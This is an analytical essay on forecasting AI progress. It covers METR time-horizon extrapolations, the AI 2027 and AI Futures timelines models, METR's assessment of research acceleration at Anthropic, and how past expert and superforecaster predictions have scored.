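*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's newest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information and puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one work week. If a work week is 40 hours, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is log2(167/40), or 2.1, doublings away. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with an average of every seven months since 2019.

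| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | July 2030 | April 2033 |

Setting the threshold at year-long tasks instead of month-long ones delays the forecast date by 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds another 8 to 18 months, because time horizons at the higher success rate are four to six times shorter.

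If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it would reach a career-long task by 2033, and by 2060 it would be hundreds of quadrillions of times today's length. Someone who expects human-level AI around 2060 therefore can't get that date by choosing a longer task. The trend could slow down, but each doubling would have to take about four years to delay year-long tasks until 2050. Unless the slowdown is that severe, decades of disagreement must come from whether completing test tasks of any length shows that AI can do human-level work.

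### How the trend has held

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks instead of 170, gives the same long-run figure but a much faster recent pace:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
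| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

According to Faisal, the doubling time in the November 2026 update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than the earlier figure of 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks again, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task set and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

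Errors in the estimates of how long people take on the tasks seem to affect the doubling time less. METR treats these times as exactly known, though some come from only a few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would move a forecast date by about five months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but METR has not published the data needed to check.

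Part of the growth may also have been easier to achieve than it looked. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. The best models moved through that range as they went from tasks of about 4 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) to tasks of an hour (Claude Sonnet 3.7, early 2025). This similarity in difficulty can't explain the growth since then.

The larger problem is with the longest tasks. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those bounds are 3.6 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, uncertainty about the current horizon alone makes a forecast date uncertain by more than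 a year. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's time horizon of about a week depends partly on those estimates.

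Over one year, the trend has been a useful guide, though it slightly underestimated progress. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she raised the estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By November, the best models had already reached about 40 hours.

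### Whether progress is speeding up

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests for a change in pace by fitting different curves to part of the data and checking how well each predicts the rest. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The likely cause is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

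That kind of speed-up might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its computing budget to 50%, it increases this training 50-fold without buying more chips. After that, it can at most double the share, so any growth beyond that has to come from a larger budget. The 3.6-month doubling time does not reflect the predicted slowdown so far.

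METR has since found evidence of a further acceleration at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which mostly covers well-specified tasks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

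If a forecaster's threshold is 60 points above today's best model, it is four years away at the old pace and about two at the new one. But the ratio of the new pace to the old ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. At 1.4 times the old pace, the threshold is almost three years away. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

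METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

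According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly training methods were improving and details about what might hold back further progress. METR acknowledged that readers must therefore take more of its conclusions on trust than METR would like.

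The redactions matter because Anthropic's public statements had been less informative than its private ones. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

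The assessment is good evidence about the past year at one company, because METR saw the data and took no payment. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, because a forecaster has to know whether the speed-up will continue, and most of what METR learned about that isn't public.

### How AI 2027 used the trend

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast that draws on the time-horizon trend. In its scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published the scenario in April 2025, but their median dates were somewhat later.

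One of the calculations behind the scenario extended METR's trend until AI could do the work of a company's best programmers. It gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take:

d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, this approaches 10 × d. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Starting from 40 hours, the two kinds of growth compare as follows:

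| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Working year | 23 months | 18 months |
| 40-year career | 44 months | 27 months |
| Tasks of any length | Never | 40 months |

The choice between constant and shrinking doubling times makes little difference to forecasts for nearby targets, but a large difference for distant ones. Shrinking doubling times also make the forecast less sensitive to the measured horizon. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, at 2.4 minutes, year-long tasks would be 62 months away with constant doubling times but 32 months away with shrinking ones.

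A central objection in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) was that the shape of the scenario's curve guaranteed an early date from almost any starting point. The forecast therefore mostly reflected the choice of curve, which titotal thought was poorly justified. Several quite different curves also fitted METR's few data points about equally well but implied very different futures.

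The authors accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that can do every task a person can has no longest task, so its horizon is infinite. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon must have grown faster than any exponential at some point. The authors also expected later doublings to require fewer new skills, since someone who can manage a one-year project is probably close to managing a two-year one.

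This is a good argument that the curve will steepen eventually, if AI reaches that level at all. It isn't a reason to think that the steepening began in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. Epoch AI's later finding of acceleration is more favorable to the forecast. But reasoning models may have caused a single increase in pace, and a few years of data can't easily distinguish that from a curve that keeps getting steeper.

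### The AI Futures Model

In the model that replaced this calculation in December 2025, the first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster chooses the horizon such an AI would need. The model converts this horizon into effective computing power, then projects when a company will have that much. As AI takes over coding and research, software progress speeds up, bringing the later milestones closer.

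The required horizon is largely a guess. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required horizon at an 80% success rate from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings from the extrapolation. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

By August, the group itself was listing "huge weaknesses" in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth can lead to vastly different dates. Both points are close to titotal's main concerns.

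They therefore began to rely more on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would need to reach 20, and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

But the current uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the result of the simple calculation to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

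A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs without knowing the other results.

Even within the group, the forecasts differed greatly. These were the dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

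| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters use the same model and data. Their medians are only about two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Lifland is much more open than Kokotajlo to the possibility that the trend will stop or that reaching the chosen level won't be enough.

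### Dates that moved both ways

The group's dates moved later with the December 2025 model, then earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August to between 70% and 90%. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 by August.

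METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) counted 80% of the 0.9 increase METR measured, and so estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

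Their new forecasts are mainly for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it likely to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

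They reached this conclusion partly from simple extrapolations of AI's skill at choosing research directions, uplift, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold effect, and the median date among those runs was February 2027.

Filtering the runs is a reasonable way to update the model if its structure is right, but the model gave this outcome a probability of less than 4%, which is also a reason to doubt the structure. The runs that remain have unusual inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were closer to 1.3. If 80% of that speed-up came from AI, the effect would be only about 1.24.

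The group has moved its dates in both directions, which counts in its favor, since people who only wanted to defend the 2027 scenario would not have published later dates in 2025. But all the authors changed their dates within three months because of one assessment of one company, so another assessment could lead them to change back.

### Whether a longer horizon means human-level work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR gives several reasons why even a long horizon doesn't imply this. It times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and experienced employees are faster. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the results, while most jobs involve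 other people and less definite goals.

A 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task, either. On tasks near the length of its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who needs one of the tasks it always failed gains nothing by letting it try again.

On the other hand, a working year may be too demanding a target. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of an employee's year consists of shorter tasks. An AI with a horizon of a month might manage most of them.

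If AI's performance in real jobs trails its performance on METR's tests by a constant factor, it will reach the same level in those jobs after a short delay. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with OpenAI and Google data on AI's work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at the recent pace and about three years at the long-run pace.

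But Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. Four months is too short to establish a separate trend, but if the difference persists, the delay would keep growing, and a date calculated from METR's tests could be wrong by decades.

Some kinds of work may have no trend to extend yet. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from that result.

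## How AI forecasts have scored so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will match people at most work in 2045. But for about a decade, researchers have also collected forecasts of nearer events, such as AI systems' test scores, and many of those outcomes are now known. The results show how well people have foreseen AI progress one to ten years ahead.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters' accuracy is most often measured with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

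Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a new AI model will pass a certain test this year, and a 30% chance that its maker's revenue will double. The model passes, but revenue doesn't double. The two scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

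Under this rule, exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%. If she reports 100% instead, she gets 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, so her expected score rises to 0.30.

The score also depends on the questions. Someone who answers 1% to a hundred questions about unlikely disasters will probably score almost perfectly without much skill. Brier scores are therefore only useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

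### Forecasts of test scores

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts mostly failed to change each other's minds about long-term dangers, but they also answered questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI then achieved:

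| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The experts were less surprised, but this improves their Brier scores only a little. Both groups thought gold was very unlikely on the olympiad question, so the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. The same improvements in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

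Superforecasters still did as well as experts overall, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which isn't statistically significant. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

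Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, by Epoch AI's count, took the AI Digest survey about the year ahead. Most had some experience in AI but had worked in it for five years or less. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model that OpenAI had just announced, where it had one:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
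|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two medians were almost exactly right, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and newer models might have scored higher. Forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on OSWorld. Their largest error was on Cybench, where they expected a gain of 27 percentage points and the actual gain was 47. Some had thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these might bring more scrutiny.

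This survey looked one year ahead instead of three, which probably helped. But its respondents also followed AI closely and had just seen o3 raise the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from the shorter period and how much from better-informed forecasters.

Some forecasts by FRI's LEAP panel have proved wrong within months. When panelists forecast FrontierMath scores in 2025, the best model scored 19%. Members of the public who answered the same question gave a median forecast of 27% by the end of the year, but a Google model reached 29% in August, as Murphy and colleagues report.

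Experts were further off in a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks of the survey's close.

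However, a reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had covered three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no AI had solved before. The forecast was too low, but the jump from 7% to 33% makes the advance look larger than it was.

### Forecasts of AI's effects

The AI Digest survey's median forecasts were less accurate for AI's effects outside tests. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or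 triple in a year, so even starting from $6.4 billion, they would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

The forecasters who underestimated AI's commercial success also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Three of the survey's yes-or-no questions resolved, all about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If we treat the medians as one person's forecasts, the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the biggest error, the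 low forecast for weapons, fits other evidence. In a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that AI had passed one critical threshold early that year, although most of the experts had not expected this until 2030.

Forecasters have overestimated progress in some other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, and the median expert expected 60 times as much. Adjusting all technology forecasts toward faster progress to correct for the errors about AI would have made these forecasts worse.

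### Milestones in the surveys of researchers

The AI Impacts surveys provide a longer record, because they have asked researchers to predict when AI will reach specific milestones since 2016. In the first survey, 352 researchers estimated dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), compared their median dates with what had happened by then. He counted six milestones as earlier than expected and six as later. AI could write a high school history essay in 2023, the year the researchers had predicted.

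The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine of the same milestones had arrived before their new median dates and none had arrived late. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five milestones that researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median date for an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027.

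The score was nine to nothing partly because Alexander graded the 2022 survey in June 2023, before any milestone could have been late. The earliest median date was 2024. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the date by which researchers gave them a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early, but eight already had.

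One explanation is that researchers choose a waiting time that sounds right for a hard problem, without thinking much about particular dates. If so, they would give the same wait in every survey, and the predicted date would move six years later between 2016 and 2022. If they had a real date in mind and learned nothing new, it wouldn't move at all. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. Forecasts chosen by waiting time may look very accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next, which would also explain how the first group did so well.

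Researchers were also poor at predicting the order of the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. In 2016, one of the milestones researchers expected soonest was AI beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds, with a median date of 2020, but AI still hadn't done it by mid-2023. It also couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans, which they had expected by 2021 or 2022. The milestone they expected last, in 2066, was proving new theorems as difficult as those in the top mathematics journals.

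### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2022, researchers predicted that AI would prove such theorems in 2037, 29 years earlier than previously forecast. This was still at least 11 years too late, because by the fall of 2026 AI was solving problems far harder than most of what those journals publish.

The best-known examples are from the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Until 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. The first that AI solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI published the proof on September 8, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

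On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof by working with Claude, the company's model. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published only 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper.

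Volunteers confirmed the proof by the next day, though no person could read that much code in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis used in the proof. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic.

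Forecasters had thought it possible, but unlikely, that AI would solve one of these problems so soon. In 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

One early solution doesn't refute a forecast of 10%, but the forecasts for the olympiad and for publishable theorems were wrong in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. People at OpenAI were surprised too. The company set its system to work on all six open problems on September 1, a week before it announced the result. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

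The panel's low forecasts could still score well, because under the question's rules a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if OpenAI's announcement counted as publication, the earliest possible date for recognition would be September 2028. The institute took seven years to recognize the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture.

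In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he put the chance for 2027 at only 2% after reading these rules. For 2030 he gave 40%, twice the panel's median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, but a different company solved the problem.

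If the institute recognizes an AI solution by the end of 2030, Mayland's forecast will score 0.36 and the median expert's 0.63, where lower is better. If recognition comes in 2031, his will score 0.16 and the median expert's 0.04. The experts will then have the better score even though AI solved the problem years earlier than they expected.

A stricter forecast, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work without human help and a mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably won't count, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. OpenAI's proof could count once a journal publishes it.

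Even that may lead to argument. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI trained its system on their sessions. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was released. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

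### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known people have expected far too much of AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad came true. The Ledger counts the other four as misses: Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

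The Ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence of how often AI company leaders are right. It also grades each prediction as a hit or a miss, regardless of how confident the forecaster was. If Amodei had given his failed prediction a 60% chance, its Brier score would be 0.36, compared with 1 if he had been certain. A prediction that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true.

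Progress in 2025 also fell short of the AI 2027 scenario, so famous people aren't the only ones who have been too optimistic. AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, depending partly on what people were forecasting. Recent surveys have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and its progress in mathematics. The overly optimistic forecasts were mostly about jobs, physical tasks or AI that surpasses people at everything.

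### The claim that AI is always 20 years away

Since AI research began, people have predicted faster progress than occurred. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Skeptics say forecasters have been promising AI in about 20 years ever since.

The usual evidence is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made over several decades, and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Most of the predictions fell outside that range, and a third of 95 is only about 32. The sample was also not representative, because the predictions came from whatever books, articles and interviews the collectors had found. People who expect AI soon, or have a striking date to offer, are also more likely to publish a prediction.

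Alexander describes a similar rule, which he calls Platt's Law after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. He suggests this is because 30 years is close enough to interest listeners but far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check.

Newer forecasts don't follow either rule, because the median predicted waits in the AI Impacts surveys and on Metaculus have become much shorter. Forecasters may have shortened them too slowly or too quickly.

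Forecasters who keep predicting the same wait aren't always mistaken. Suppose AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, however long people have already waited. Then the median wait is always 20 years, and a forecaster who says "20 years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 is right each time. A constant chance would describe AI poorly, because it ignores the growth in computing power and investment. Still, a series of failed predictions doesn't show that the next one will fail.

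### Whether short-range skill carries over to decades

All of these results cover ten years or less, while many timelines span several decades. If people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, we could find the best short-range forecasters and adopt their timelines.

FRI divided participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters' estimates were not consistently higher or lower than the others'. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

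Skill on these questions gives no reason to prefer the worried or the unworried side, but this doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. The test was also weak. It had only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so luck would have affected which group a person ended up in.

The AI Digest survey similarly found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. The first group predicted higher test scores, but one year of scores isn't enough to determine how well test results indicate progress toward HLMI.

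A more basic problem, according to Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), is that tournaments work by giving people quick feedback on their accuracy, and feedback on forecasts about the distant future is slow. Organizers can ask about nearer events that might indicate what will happen later, but good indicators are hard to find.

Platforms that collect many people's forecasts have a much larger record, but it too is short-range. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* analyzed about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, with forecasts made anywhere from hours to years ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that events generally happened about as often as forecast, though there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.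 AI also seems harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession on both the AI questions and the full set, but their advantage was only about 70% as large on the AI questions. That gap may exist because the AI questions were more difficult.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that in July 2026 FRI found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. AI systems make forecasts much cheaper to produce, but nobody knows how accurate they or human forecasters are over decades. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how the systems' success declines as questions become less like traditional forecasting questions.

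The one direct test over a longer period comes from world politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time.

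So long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless, and knowing the subject can help. If this also held for AI, the experts' smaller errors on the tournament's AI questions would be a reason to give their long-range forecasts somewhat more weight than the superforecasters'. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose to ask about things that rarely change. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, so someone who expects little change will usually be right. By contrast, the best AI score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 41% in roughly a year.

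More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is almost no help in deciding which group to trust.

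## Which forecasting methods could earn trust, and for what

A forecaster who wants people to believe a prediction about 2045 needs to show skill before then. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and most replace the distant question with something people can check sooner, such as a nearer event, a known answer or another group's opinion.

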